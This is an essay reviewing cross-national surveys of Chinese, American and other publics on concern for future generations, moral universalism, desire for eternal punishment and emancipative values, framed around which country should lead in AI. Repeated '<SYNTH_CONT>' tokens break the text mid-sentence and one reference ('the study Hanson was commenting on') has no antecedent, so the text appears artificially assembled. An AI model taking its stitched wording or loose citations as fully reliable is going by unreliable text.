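Chinese respondents rated ten of the twelve principles higher than Americans did. The principle closest to the worry about advanced AI is not causing the end of humanity and civilization. By the counts Hiromitsu and colleagues report, 82 percent of Chinese respondents and 69 percent of Americans called it "appropriate" or "very appropriate". Support for avoiding harm to future people was nearly equal, at 72 percent in China and 74 percent in the United States, though this principle ranked first among Americans and eighth among Chinese respondents.

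This looks like a modest Chinese lead, but the samples differ in ways that seriously weaken the comparison. About 92 percent of the Chinese respondents lived in cities, compared with 36 percent of the Americans, and 85 percent had a degree, compared with 33 percent. Only two of the Chinese respondents were 65 or older, compared with 111 of the Americans. City dwellers in the American sample gave higher ratings than other respondents, so the heavily urban Chinese sample may exaggerate how much the Chinese public as a whole cares.

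After Hiromitsu and colleagues adjusted for age, education, residence, parenthood and a few other characteristics, the Chinese ratings were still a little higher on average, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The adjusted Chinese ratings were higher on six principles, lower on two and about the same on four. They were most clearly higher on keeping the world clean, passing on the civilization we inherited and earning the good opinion of later generations. Americans gave higher ratings to equal well-being and (less clearly) to avoiding harm. The adjustment is rough because it relies on only 42 respondents to estimate the views of Chinese people outside cities.

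Answering habits may also contribute. People tended to rate nearly every principle as good, and some national samples did so more than others. Japan's average is 0.42 below the American average, about twice the gap between the United States and China. If part of Japan's low score reflects how Japanese people use rating scales, the same could be true of China's higher score.

One way around this is to compare how people in each country rate each principle relative to their own average. Hiromitsu and colleagues did this and drew a map that places countries with similar preferences close together. The United States, France and China are on one side of its main axis, and India and the UAE are on the other. In each of the first three countries, people gave relatively high ratings to the survival of humanity and relatively low ones to not disadvantaging future people without good reason.

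But a two-dimensional map of twelve ratings leaves out some differences. A simple check is to subtract each country's average from its column in the table and calculate the distance between columns (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). The distance from the United States is 0.35 for India, 0.36 for France and 0.50 for China. Only Japan is further, at 0.61. These distances are imprecise because there were about 500 people per country, but they give little support to the idea that Americans and Chinese people have especially similar views about the future.

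The twelve principles also don't combine into reliable overall scores. Hiromitsu and colleagues sort them into *Survival Justice* (preventing irreversible harm) and *Distributive Justice* (sharing benefits and burdens between generations). When they analysed all respondents together, they found no stable groups of principles. When they analysed countries and age groups separately, two groups of principles often appeared, but the principles in each group varied. The principle about the survival of humanity fell into the distributive group among young Americans, as did avoiding harm and keeping the world clean among middle-aged Chinese respondents. An average for Survival Justice may therefore combine different attitudes in the two countries.

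We also can't tell from the ratings which future people respondents had in mind. Someone who agrees that "we" should pass on our civilization may be thinking of all humanity, or only of their own nation. The free-text answers don't settle this, because the researchers coded words such as "grandchild" and "offspring" in the same category as "future generation". This ambiguity matters because a public that mostly wants its own civilization to continue might support a risky race for AI if it believed that losing would endanger that civilization, even if the race also endangered everyone else's descendants.

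### Laws and institutions for future people

*Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025) reports a survey on more practical ways of protecting future generations. Its 2,938 participants came from ten countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea but not China. They widely supported giving future people more legal protection than those people have now. They also favoured giving at least some future people legal personhood and standing, which would allow someone to bring a case on their behalf. In some lawmaking scenarios, participants put the interests of future people ahead of those of people alive today.

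In an earlier survey, more than 1,000 American adults rated from 0 to 100 how much their legal system protects various groups and how much it should. Verfassungsblog's *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022) reports that they wanted two and a half to three times as much protection for people in the far future as they thought the law provides, or about as much as they thought living people already have. Liberals and conservatives showed the same overall pattern. However, respondents could raise one group's rating without lowering another's, while legislators often have to trade off protections between groups.

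Fairbrother (2024), in *Potential Institutions for Future Generations*, surveyed 1,000 members of online panels in each of Sweden, Brazil, India, Italy, Nigeria and the United States about ten specific reforms. A publicly funded council of experts on the future was the most popular in every country except the United States, where it ranked fourth. Respondents also liked reserving some seats in parliament for members under 35 and requiring legislators to debate how a new law would affect future generations. They were much less keen on lowering the voting age to 15.

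Respondents also disliked the idea that future generations should pay for government programmes that mostly benefit those generations. Supporters of the idea hope it would make climate policy easier to pass, because people alive today wouldn't have to pay for it. Some respondents may have disliked it because they think it's unfair to leave bills to their descendants, which would suggest real concern for them. But others may simply distrust public debt. Fairbrother suggests that such distrust may be why Americans on the political right supported the other reforms slightly more than those on the left.

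People who said they were more willing to make sacrifices for future generations supported the reforms more. So did people who think more about the distant consequences of their everyday behaviour, which suggests that ordinary foresight and concern for later generations are connected among individuals. It doesn't follow that the more patient of two countries cares more about future people. Trust in existing institutions also made a difference, especially in the United States, where the effect was large. Someone who cares deeply about the future may still oppose a new council because they expect politicians to appoint their friends to it.

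A Chinese version of this survey would therefore be hard to interpret. Most Chinese people seem to trust the central government, so high support for a new state body to protect future generations might reflect little more than that trust.

### How far ahead Americans look

*Mapping the personality of (exceptional) intergenerational concern* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) also gives evidence about how far into the future Americans' concern extends. Participants rated each of the seven statements of the Longtermism Beliefs Scale from 0 to 100 four times, thinking of people 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 years from now. The researchers classified someone as a "longtermist" if their average rating was at least 75 for the nearest date and no lower for the later ones.

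About a quarter of Americans meet this standard, according to Syropoulos and colleagues. The share was 27, 25 and 21 percent in three of their samples, each with 691 to 782 people from Prolific. The exact share depends on the researchers' choice of cut-off and on who signs up for paid surveys. Still, a surprisingly large minority care as much about people in the year 1,002,000 as about people in the year 3000. Earlier research also found that people with high scores give more money to charities that work on the distant future, so their answers match their behavior to some extent.

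In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos showed about 500 Americans a list of the present generation and the next 50, each lasting 25 years, and asked how much moral concern each one deserved. On average, concern fell to zero after 28 generations, or about 700 years. Respondents also thought that society should consider the next 17 generations in collective decisions, and that elected officials should consider the next 16 when making laws.

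The average of 28 generations does not describe a typical American. Answers could range from 0 to 50, and their standard deviation was 21. Evenly spread answers would have a standard deviation of only about 14, and even if everyone had chosen either 0 or 50, it would be just under 25. Many people must therefore have answered near one end or the other. Some Americans stop caring after a few generations, some never stop, and relatively few are likely to stop at around 700 years. The measure also counts even the slightest concern, so it shows how far into the future people care but not how much they would do about it.

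A second group of about 500 people guessed what the average American would say. They underestimated all three figures, guessing 21 generations for moral concern and 13 for both kinds of decision. The gap for moral concern amounts to about 175 years, as The Conversation reported in 2026. Law and colleagues think these underestimates may help explain why long-term policies are rare, since people who believe few others share their view are less likely to speak up for it. They also argue that respondents probably weren't pretending to care to fit in, because respondents thought others cared less.

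That second argument is weaker than it looks, because people often like to think of themselves as better than average. If respondents exaggerated their own concern but judged other people accurately, the results would show the same gap. Law and colleagues suggest also measuring behaviour, which would help tell these explanations apart. They also suggest that the gap may be smaller in countries with a stronger long-term orientation. That could include China, but they surveyed only Americans.

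### What happens when there is a cost

Almost everyone agrees that people shouldn't ruin the future, so it's more informative to ask what they would give up to avoid doing so. Hiromitsu and colleagues came close to asking this in the second part of their survey. Respondents imagined that their government wanted to raise taxes to combat climate change, raise taxes to reduce its debt, or ban the development of an advanced technology. The government would defend each policy with the twelve principles, and respondents selected all the arguments they found persuasive. The table gives the percentage who selected none.

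| Country | Climate tax | Tax to reduce debt | Technology ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.4 | 18.6 | 17.4 |
| China | 6.6 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| France | 14.7 | 17.2 | 15.5 |
| Japan | 16.0 | 17.6 | 16.4 |
| India | 3.2 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| UAE | 3.6 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| South Africa | 6.6 | 13.4 | 11.4 |

The question about technology described one that would benefit people today but harm people in the future, with artificial intelligence and nuclear technology as examples. Americans were more than twice as likely as Chinese respondents to reject every argument for banning it. Adjusting for age, education and the other characteristics shrinks the gap from about 10 percentage points to about 5, but the gap remains statistically significant. For the two taxes, the adjusted gap isn't significant. In both countries, no argument for the ban was more popular than avoiding harm to future people, which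 28 percent of Americans and 37 percent of Chinese respondents selected.

The question doesn't show that the Chinese public is readier than the American public to restrain AI for the sake of later generations. Someone can find an argument for a ban persuasive and still oppose the ban, and the survey didn't measure support for one. The question also presented the harm as an official prediction, while in reality people disagree about whether AI will harm future generations at all. And respondents had to imagine that their country was the only one in the world, which removes the most common reason for refusing to slow down, that a rival might not. Even if Chinese and American respondents would all accept a ban under that assumption, they could still reject one in the real world.

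Most of the people who rejected every argument had rated each of the twelve principles positively in the first part of the survey, so they weren't indifferent to the future. Their explanations suggest that many objected to the policy itself. For the climate tax, 18 percent of them mentioned taxes, compared with 3 percent of the people who found some argument persuasive. Hiromitsu and colleagues also point to earlier research on public finances, in which people became more willing to postpone a burden as its details became more concrete.

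To test the effect of mentioning a cost, Fairbrother randomly assigned respondents to read one of four messages before they judged the proposed institutions. One warned that better representation of future generations would probably mean paying more for things that benefit them. The others were about catastrophic risks, the sacrifices of earlier generations, and climate change. He expected the warning to reduce support, but which message people read made no detectable difference. This is mildly encouraging, although the warning named no amount or tax, and Fairbrother says it may have been too weak to matter.

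Andre and colleagues (2024) asked people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Just over two thirds of people worldwide said they would, while almost nine in ten said that their government should do more. So most people still agreed when asked to pay a small, specific amount, but fewer did than when no amount was mentioned. Since nobody collected the money, some of those who said yes might have refused to pay.

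Attitudes to climate change are also an imperfect guide to concern for future generations, because people who expect floods and heatwaves in their own lifetime may pay to protect themselves. Similarly, someone may want strict AI rules because they fear for their own job or safety, and could stop supporting those rules if the remaining dangers were a century away. A better survey question would keep the benefits and harms in separate generations, as Hiromitsu and colleagues did, but would also specify what respondents would give up and include a rival country. For example, it could ask Chinese and American respondents whether they would accept ten years of slower growth to make AI safer for people born after 2100, first if the other country did the same, and then if it didn't.

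## How widely people draw their circle of moral concern

Most people would help their sister before a neighbour, a neighbour before someone in a distant province, and a compatriot before a foreigner. Animals usually come after people, and machines after animals. The publics of two countries can differ in whom they include, in how steeply their concern falls with social distance, and in whether they want some people to suffer. The best data measure how steeply concern falls and suggest a large gap between China and the United States. Data on concern for animals and AI systems are much more limited.

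### From a split to a moral weight

In the Global Universalism Survey, each respondent split money three times. Two of the splits were between someone closer to the respondent and a stranger from their own country, and the third was between a compatriot and a stranger from anywhere in the world. Interviewers chose at random whether the closer person was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, someone of the same religion or someone of the same ethnicity.

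Cappelen and colleagues use a simple model to interpret the answers. Suppose that someone gives moral weight α<sub>G</sub> to a member of their group and α<sub>S</sub> to a stranger, and that u(x) is the good that x dollars do for whoever receives them. That person will choose the split that maximises

α<sub>G</sub> u(x<sub>G</sub>) + α<sub>S</sub> u(x<sub>S</sub>)

If u is logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the money does the same amount of good, the group member gets the share α<sub>G</sub> / (α<sub>G</sub> + α<sub>S</sub>). It follows that

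α<sub>S</sub> / α<sub>G</sub> = x<sub>S</sub> / x<sub>G</sub>

Someone who gives $740 to a friend and $260 to a stranger assigns the stranger about 35 percent (260/740) of the friend's moral weight.

The exact figure depends on the assumption that utility is logarithmic. If extra money loses its value faster than this assumption implies, people have a stronger reason to split evenly, so an uneven split reveals more favouritism. With u(x) = −1/x, for example, the ratio is squared, so the same split implies that the stranger has only 12 percent of the friend's weight. Cappelen and colleagues use the share given to the more distant person as their score, which doesn't require choosing between these assumptions. The score runs from 0 to 100, with 50 for an even split, and gives equal weight to the domestic and foreign divisions.

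The score also doesn't measure how much people care overall. One public might give friends 80 percent of the weight it gives itself and strangers 40 percent, while another gives both groups 20 percent. The second is perfectly universalist, but the first would give up more to help a stranger. If advanced AI made a state so rich that it could help foreigners at little cost, the overall level of concern might matter more than the ratio.

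### China, the United States and other countries

Country averages range from about 26 in China, India and Israel to 46 in Ethiopia. The United States ranks 42nd of the 60 countries, counting up from China, which has the lowest average. If the averages follow a bell curve, the American average is about 40.

| Share given to the more distant person (%) | Where this is the average | Implied weight (logarithmic) | Implied weight (money loses value faster) |
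|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | China, India, Israel | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 37 | All respondents | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| about 40 | United States (estimated from its rank) | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 46 | Ethiopia | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 50 | An even split | 1 | 1 |

The weights in the table describe someone who splits the money exactly as their country does on average, which few people do. Worldwide, about 27 percent split evenly, 6 percent always give everything to the closer person, and 60 percent favour the closer person without giving them everything. The other 7 percent lean slightly towards the stranger.

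Differences between countries account for 8.4 percent of the variation in these scores, about twice the share that Kirkland and colleagues found for moral expansiveness. Combined with the spread of the national averages, this implies a standard deviation of about 14 points within a country. China and the United States also differ by about 14 points, a standardised difference of around 1. A randomly chosen American would therefore be more universalist than a randomly chosen Chinese person roughly three times in four. This estimate is crude because it relies on a rank and assumes a bell curve, while the real scores cluster at 50. But even half that gap would be larger than most differences between countries in moral expansiveness.

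Some details of the Chinese survey may have affected its result. Local restrictions kept interviewers from asking about someone of the respondent's own ethnicity, so they asked about someone else. People elsewhere favour a person of their own ethnicity less than they favour relatives or friends, so the change may make Chinese respondents look more partial than they are, though probably only by a point or so. The interviews also took place late in 2020, when the pandemic had closed China's borders and may have hardened attitudes to foreigners.

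Chinese respondents seem to think it is right to favour their own group as much as they do. Interviewers asked half of all respondents to divide the money in the way they thought was morally right. On average, these respondents gave their own group only 0.6 percentage points less than the other half did, and about 95 percent of the gap between China and Ethiopia remained. Many people apparently think they ought to favour those close to them, and anyone who agrees will see the Chinese score as a sign of loyalty.

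Western countries do not consistently score higher than others. Germany and France rank 19th and 20th from the bottom, below South Africa and South Korea, and the five highest-scoring countries are Ethiopia, Zambia, Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Brazil. Cappelen and colleagues found that richer countries were, if anything, slightly less universalist (a correlation of −0.24, with a p-value of 0.07), although psychologists have often described rich Western countries as unusually impartial. Anyone who prefers an American lead in AI to a Chinese one because Americans score higher on universalism should, for the same reason, prefer a Brazilian or Nigerian lead to either.

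The domestic and foreign scores also need separating. The negative correlation with income comes entirely from the domestic score (−0.43), while the foreign score is unrelated (−0.01). East Asian publics tend to be more even-handed between their own groups and other compatriots than between compatriots and foreigners, while Western Europeans tend to be the opposite. The foreign score is more relevant to AI because it bears on how a leading state would treat people in other countries. If China follows the regional pattern, its combined score understates how strongly its people favour compatriots over foreigners.

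The policy implications of these preferences are less clear. In rich Western countries, universalists are noticeably more likely to want their government to help the poor abroad and protect the global environment. In low- and middle-income countries, where Cappelen and colleagues place China, universalism explains very little of people's political views. Local restrictions also prevented interviewers from asking some policy questions in China. So the fact that the Chinese public splits money less evenly doesn't show that it wants a harsher foreign policy.

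In the rich West, graduates and city dwellers are more universalist than their compatriots, but in low- and middle-income countries they are less universalist. Older people, men and people with higher incomes are less universalist in all groups of countries. These effects are small (about 5 points between the ages of 20 and 80), but they suggest that the people who run either country may be a little more partial than the public.

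### Reversed answers

About 11 percent of the divisions gave more money to the more distant person than to the closer one. A few people may really prefer strangers to their relatives. Cappelen and colleagues could check this because the same interviews included a question about whether the respondent had helped a stranger in the past month.

Respondents who gave strangers more of the money were also more likely to have helped a stranger, but only up to an even split. Among those who gave strangers more than half, the people who gave the most were the least likely to have helped. Cappelen and colleagues concluded that many of these respondents, or their interviewers, had mixed up the two amounts.

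They therefore reversed the answers of anyone who never gave the more distant person less than half of the money and gave that person more than half in at least half of the divisions. This affected 4,328 people, or 6.8 percent of the sample. Typically, such a person had given everything to the more distant recipient in every division, so the correction moved them from 100 to 0. In a country where one respondent in ten had answered this way, the correction would lower the national average by 10 points.

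Recoding data after seeing it can look like choosing the rule that gives the nicest results. To address this, Cappelen and colleagues also published the original answers and repeated their analyses with them. They also tried dropping the respondents whose answers they had recoded, along with an equal number from the same country whose scores were the mirror image. Both alternatives gave very similar results overall, with one important exception concerning democracy.

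### Does living in a democracy widen the circle?

Democratic countries are somewhat more universalist than others at the same level of income (a correlation of 0.42). That could be because democracy makes people more impartial, because impartial people build democracies, or because something else encourages both.

To separate these explanations, Cappelen and colleagues compared age groups. In some countries the young have spent more of their lives under democracy than the old, and in others less. If democracy makes people more universalist, the young in the first group of countries should be more universalist than the usual age difference would predict. Each extra point of lifetime democracy, on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with 0.38 more points of universalism, but this result stops being statistically significant when one uses the original answers instead of the recoded ones.

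They also compared immigrants living in the same country. Those from more democratic countries treated their own groups and domestic strangers more equally, but there was no detectable difference in how they treated foreign strangers. This sample was smaller, at most 2,741 migrants, and people who leave an autocracy may not be typical of those who stay.

Even if the first estimate is right, it leaves most of the roughly 14-point gap between the United States and China unexplained, because a whole life at the top of the democracy scale rather than the bottom would add only 3.8 points. Older causes may account for some of the rest. Universalism is lower in countries whose ancestral societies had tight extended families or relied heavily on irrigation, which required close cooperation with neighbours. These are only correlations, but if they reflect causes, the Chinese public's partiality is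 unlikely to disappear quickly, even if China's government changes.

### Whom people trust

China scores very high on the World Values Survey's general question about whether most people can be trusted. This can be compatible with its low score for universalism, because respondents decide for themselves who "most people" are. Someone thinking of colleagues and townspeople can say yes while distrusting outsiders.

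Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011) used more specific questions from the same survey to estimate how wide a circle people have in mind, which they call the *radius of trust*. They found a narrower radius in Confucian countries, and adjusting for this lowers China's high level of trust. Cappelen and colleagues describe the index that later researchers adopted as average trust in family, neighbours and people one knows, minus average trust in people one meets for the first time, people of another religion and foreigners.

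Countries with more universalist publics tend to have a wider radius of trust. The index is higher where people trust insiders much more than outsiders, and its correlation with universalism is −0.41, or −0.64 after allowing for income. This agreement between two surveys with quite different questions is some evidence that the money-splitting task measures more than a wish to sound impartial.

Like the universalism score, the index is limited because it measures a difference and not a level. Suppose people in one country rate their trust in insiders at 3.6 on a four-point scale and in outsiders at 2.1, while people in another answer 2.9 and 2.1. The first public has the narrower radius, although both trust outsiders equally. Trust is also a belief about how others will behave, so a person who expects foreigners to cheat him may still think it wrong to harm them.

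### Moral expansiveness

The 30 entities on the Moral Expansiveness Scale fall into ten categories, ranging from family and friends through stigmatised people, foreigners and villains to intelligent animals, simpler animals, the environment and plants. People can give full concern to all 30 entities, whereas in the money-splitting task, giving more to one person means giving less to another.

Between 2019 and 2020, Kirkland and colleagues gave the scale to 6,665 people in 41 samples, including one from China and two from the United States. The average score was 45.9 out of 90. Only about 4 percent of the variation was between countries, so the Chinese and American averages are probably closer on this scale than on universalism, at least among students.

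Income per head, general prosperity and democracy might all define "the West", but none of them predicted a wider circle of moral concern once the researchers controlled for the others. With 41 samples, they could easily have missed a modest effect but would probably have detected a large one. Differences within countries were clearer. Women had somewhat wider circles, as did people who were less conservative on economic questions.

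Within countries, students who trusted other people more also had wider moral circles. Each additional unit on the trust measure went with 0.88 more points of expansiveness. Kirkland and colleagues describe a clear link both within and between countries, but their estimate for differences between countries was small and far from statistically significant (0.25, p = 0.61). They asked whether respondents completely trust "most other people", so the narrow Chinese reading of that phrase could partly explain the weak result between countries. Either way, a country's level of trust is not a safe guide to how widely its people draw their moral circle.

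The total score also doesn't show who is inside the circle. With three entities in each category, a person who gives full concern to every kind of human being except villains, and none to animals or nature, scores 45, almost exactly the average in the study. So does a person who gives full concern to animals, plants, the environment and their own family, and none to any other human being. If they held power, the first would treat foreigners much better than the second would, and animals much worse.

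### Animals and AI systems

Some people who prefer an American lead in AI argue that Western publics are more willing to include animals in their moral circle, and so will be more willing to include AI systems if these turn out to have experiences. If the future contains many more animals or digital minds than humans, this could outweigh every other difference between Western publics and others.

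The argument for animals is somewhat plausible, because much of the modern philosophy of animal ethics and many animal advocacy organisations come from Western countries. But an influential movement can still represent few people. Americans eat considerably more meat per person than Chinese people do, and most of it comes from factory farms. Whatever sympathy Westerners have for animals has not so far stopped them from treating animals very badly.

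The cross-national scores can't show which public cares more about animals either, because each student's total on the Moral Expansiveness Scale combines concern for animals with concern for people. Neither income nor democracy had a clear effect on the total, which is slight evidence against a broad Western advantage. But Western students may give more concern to animals and less to other entities, a difference the totals would hide.

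Universalism is an even weaker guide, because every recipient in the money-splitting task is human. People who readily extend concern to strangers may not extend it to other species. Kirkland and colleagues cite earlier research in which some people valued animals and ecosystems above human outsiders, while others did the opposite. A tendency to attribute human qualities to nonhuman things helped predict who valued nature more.

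People who believe a forest has a mind may readily believe the same of a chatbot, regardless of how much they care about foreigners. A public's concern for distant people and its concern for AI systems could therefore have different causes, and a more universalist public might be less willing than another to protect AI systems.

Neither the universalism survey nor the expansiveness scale includes an AI system, so neither offers a direct comparison on this point. Attitudes to AI are also difficult to interpret because they combine a factual belief with a moral one. Two publics might agree that a machine able to suffer deserves protection, but disagree about whether any machine can suffer. New evidence could quickly change the factual belief without changing the moral one. For now, the claim that Western publics are readier to include AI systems is a guess, and the claim about animals is only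 slightly better supported.

### Who deserves endless punishment

All of these measures treat zero as the lowest level of concern. A respondent can refuse to give a stranger any money, or place a villain outside the moral circle, but can't express a wish for someone to suffer. In the formula above, such a wish would be a negative weight. A state that acted on it would be worse for its victims than one that ignored them.

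*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a survey about the most extreme version of this wish. The researchers recruited 3,082 adults online in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Respondents rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale:

- if hell doesn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever;
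- they would create a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, if they could;
- the world should have such a system.

The researchers worried that people would agree with a statement without thinking, so they counted only respondents who also chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves this. Depending on the statement, about 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents and 10 to 14 percent of Americans met all three conditions. China is mostly atheist or agnostic, so belief in a religious hell can't be the whole explanation.

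These figures come from the 1,084 people who remained after the researchers removed everyone who failed an attention check, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave an impossible age. They also removed people whose answers were inconsistent, such as anyone who said that 80 percent of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and 60 percent deserves unbearable pain forever, because those shares total 140 percent and the limit was 110.

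Removing careless respondents changed some results a lot. In an unfiltered table covering 2,980 people, a quarter of the Chinese respondents said that at least 58 percent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. After filtering, that 58 percent fell to 10 percent. But putting the careless respondents back in hardly changed the share of people who met all three conditions. This makes sense because someone clicking at random would have only about a 4 percent chance of meeting them (3/7 × 1/11), given that three of the seven points on the scale count as agreement and "forever" was one of eleven options.

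The conditions made a much bigger difference to the gap between countries. When the researchers counted everyone who agreed that we should create hell, the figures were 18 to 20 percent in the American and British samples and 51 to 57 percent in the other four countries. China is more than 30 points above the United States on that measure, but only about 5 points above it on the stricter one. Much of the larger gap may come from a habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire proposes.

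The smaller gap could easily be due to chance. If each country contributed about a sixth of the 1,084 people, the margin of error on the difference between two countries is about 7 points. The researchers also recruited Americans and Britons through one platform, Prolific, and everyone else through another, Positly. About 39 percent of the Americans on Prolific called themselves atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14 percent in an American sample from Positly. The Positly figure is much closer to the national one. People who wanted to create hell tended to be more committed to their religion, so a more typical American sample might have come closer to the Chinese one.

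The answers may not reflect settled views in either country. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* acknowledges that hurried respondents may have used the questions to express disapproval of evil people. Hardly any of them would build a torture chamber, but the post argues that a very capable AI system could make carrying out a wish almost as easy as ticking a box, so people might get what they asked for without the effort and revulsion that would normally stop them. The danger would exist even if few people held such views, because one person in control of the system would be enough.

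## Liberty, authority and collective welfare

People often describe Americans as individualists who love liberty and Chinese people as collectivists who respect authority. Each description combines attitudes that a person can hold separately. Someone may want both free elections and much higher taxes on the rich, or may obey every official but care little about anyone outside the family. Anyone who uses these descriptions to argue about which country should lead in AI has to specify which attitudes they mean.

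### How the emancipative values index works

In *Freedom Rising* (2013), Welzel describes emancipative values as an emphasis on freedom of choice and equality of opportunities. Researchers still dispute whether scores on his index of these values are comparable across countries.

| Part | What the survey asks | Score for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Which qualities should children learn: independence, imagination, obedience? | 1 for naming independence, 1 for naming imagination, 1 for not naming obedience |
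| Equality | Should men have more right to scarce jobs? Is university more important for a boy? Do men make better political leaders? | From 0 for the strongest agreement to 1 for the strongest disagreement |
| Choice | How justifiable are homosexuality, abortion and divorce, from 1 to 10? | (answer − 1) / 9 |
| Voice | Which national goals matter most? Three of them count: more say in government, freedom of speech, and more say at work and in the community | 1 for a first choice, 0.5 for a second choice, 0 otherwise |

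Each part's score is the average of its three answers, and a person's overall score is the average of the four part scores. Suppose a respondent answers as follows:

1. She wants children to learn independence and obedience, and doesn't mention imagination. Her three scores are 1, 0 and 0, so her autonomy score is 1/3.
2. She neither agrees nor disagrees that men should have more right to scarce jobs (0.5), strongly disagrees that university is more important for boys (1), and disagrees that men make better political leaders (0.75). Her equality score is 3/4.
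3. She gives homosexuality a 2, and abortion and divorce a 5 each. These become 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9, so her choice score is 1/3.
4. Freedom of speech is her second choice from one list of goals, and more say at work is her second choice from another. She doesn't choose more say in government. Her scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so her voice score is 1/3.

Her index score is (1/3 + 3/4 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 4, or about 0.44.

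Welzel's code differs slightly from his written rules. For example, it gives 0.66 instead of 0.75 for disagreeing that men make better leaders, and it counts the workplace goal as half of the voice score instead of a third. With the code, the same respondent scores 0.45. The difference is trivial for one person, but some countries' scores have changed by no more than that in two decades.

The index is a poor guide to what people think about political freedom. Only two of the twelve questions are about free speech or a say in government. Someone who gives the most emancipative answers on children, gender, sex and family, but never chooses any of the three voice goals, scores 0.75. Someone who puts speech and participation first but gives the most traditional answers to everything else can't score above 0.25. The second person is probably the more reliable opponent of a state that would use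 AI to watch everyone and silence its critics.

Even the label for a low score is open to dispute. Welzel's appendix calls the opposite of emancipative values "obedient", which makes low scorers sound servile. The Quality of Government Institute's *Emancipative Values Index*, a data entry for the same twelve questions, calls it "protective", which suggests that low scorers are looking after something.

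### China's score and how it has changed

China scored 0.39 in its latest survey, according to the appendix to *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* (2022), a critique of Welzel's forecasts in the *Journal of Democracy*. The appendix compares the first and latest surveys since 1990 in 29 countries, including these eight:

| Country | First survey | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.37 | 0.47 |
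| Singapore | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Russia | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Vietnam | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| China | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| India | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Nigeria | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Egypt | 0.29 | 0.23 |

The 29 countries are those that have at least 15 years of data and that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, classed as "partly free" or "not free" in 1995. This excludes the United States, Sweden and Japan, which it classed as "free". The average score of the free countries has risen since the mid-1990s, and rich Western publics now give clearly more emancipative answers than most others. Swedes, for instance, agree unusually broadly that divorce and abortion are acceptable. In its overall pattern of answers, Japan is on the same side of the world's main division in values as Germany and the Netherlands.

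Each of the twelve questions accounts for about 0.08 of the index. China scores 0.12 higher than Nigeria, which is equivalent to the average respondents in the two countries giving opposite extreme answers to one and a half questions. China also scores slightly higher than India, which has held competitive elections for most of the time since independence. So a country's political system is not a reliable guide to how emancipative its people are.

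China's score has fallen slightly over a period in which the country became far richer, more urban and better educated. Welzel nevertheless estimates that emancipative values have been rising there. *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* explains that he assumes all of the difference between older and younger respondents today is a lasting difference between generations, and then adds an automatic increase for each passing year. With this method, even a country whose measured scores have declined will appear to be rising.

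The critics are right that one shouldn't treat such estimates as observations. Their comparison has limits too, because surveys taken decades apart may have reached different kinds of people, and a change of 0.02 is small enough for that to matter. The safest conclusion is that Chinese values, as this index measures them, have changed little.

### How the gap with the West widened

The study Hanson was commenting on helps explain where the difference came from. It uses 40 questions that the World Values Survey asked in all seven waves, with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. For each question, the researchers calculated every country's average answer and measured how widely those averages were spread. Between 1981 and 2022, the spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions.

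Countries moved apart fastest on the questions most closely related to emancipative values. The spread in their views grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 percent on euthanasia, and 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience. How closely a question was related to religion and tradition made no clear difference.

Australia and Pakistan are an extreme example of divergence. In their first surveys, 39 percent of Australians and 32 percent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In their latest, the figures were 18 percent and 49 percent. Countries could also diverge when only one of them changed. On average, views in Asia and Africa stayed about the same while those elsewhere shifted.

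Together with China's nearly flat score, this suggests that the gap between China and the United States widened mainly because Americans changed. The same comparison in the early 1990s would probably have shown a smaller difference. Anyone who considers the current American answers much better than the Chinese ones should therefore consider them much better than the answers Americans gave a generation ago, and should ask how stable the current answers are.

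Economic growth may not close the gap. Richer countries in Europe tend to have more distinctive values than poorer ones, but the same isn't true in Asia. In both Canada and Hong Kong, income per head rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. China took control of Hong Kong in 1997, which may have affected the result.

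Extending the trend far into the future would also be a mistake. Differences between countries grew most in the earlier waves, and among 33 countries with data for each decade, the increase between the 2000s and the 2010s was too small to detect. Neighbouring countries have become more alike. The result also depends partly on what the questions are about. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies on 150 norms for ordinary social situations, which found a general shift towards permissiveness. People in different countries may be moving in the same direction on everyday behaviour while drifting apart on sex, family and obedience.

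### Age and education within China

A national average can hide a change under way among the young. Beugelsdijk and Welzel cite interviews with Chinese grandmothers that strongly suggest a shift from collectivism towards individualism between generations. Education seems to have a similar effect. Around the world, people with more schooling tend to hold values closer to American ones, though this could be partly because they come from richer families or live in cities.

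If younger Chinese people are more emancipative and keep their values as they age, the national score should rise as they replace their elders, but so far it hasn't. People may become more traditional when they marry and have children, in which case today's young will eventually answer much as their parents do. Or something may have made people of all ages less emancipative, offsetting the effect of generational replacement. The government's efforts to steer public values could have done this.

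In a chapter of Zhong and Inglehart's book, John James Kennedy describes Chinese emancipative values as "contained" and refers to waves of conservative and liberal trends. If he is right, the 2018 survey answers may reflect one point in a cycle. This matters for long-run arguments because the people who will run China in 2050 are now mostly in their teens, twenties and thirties.

### Freedom and security

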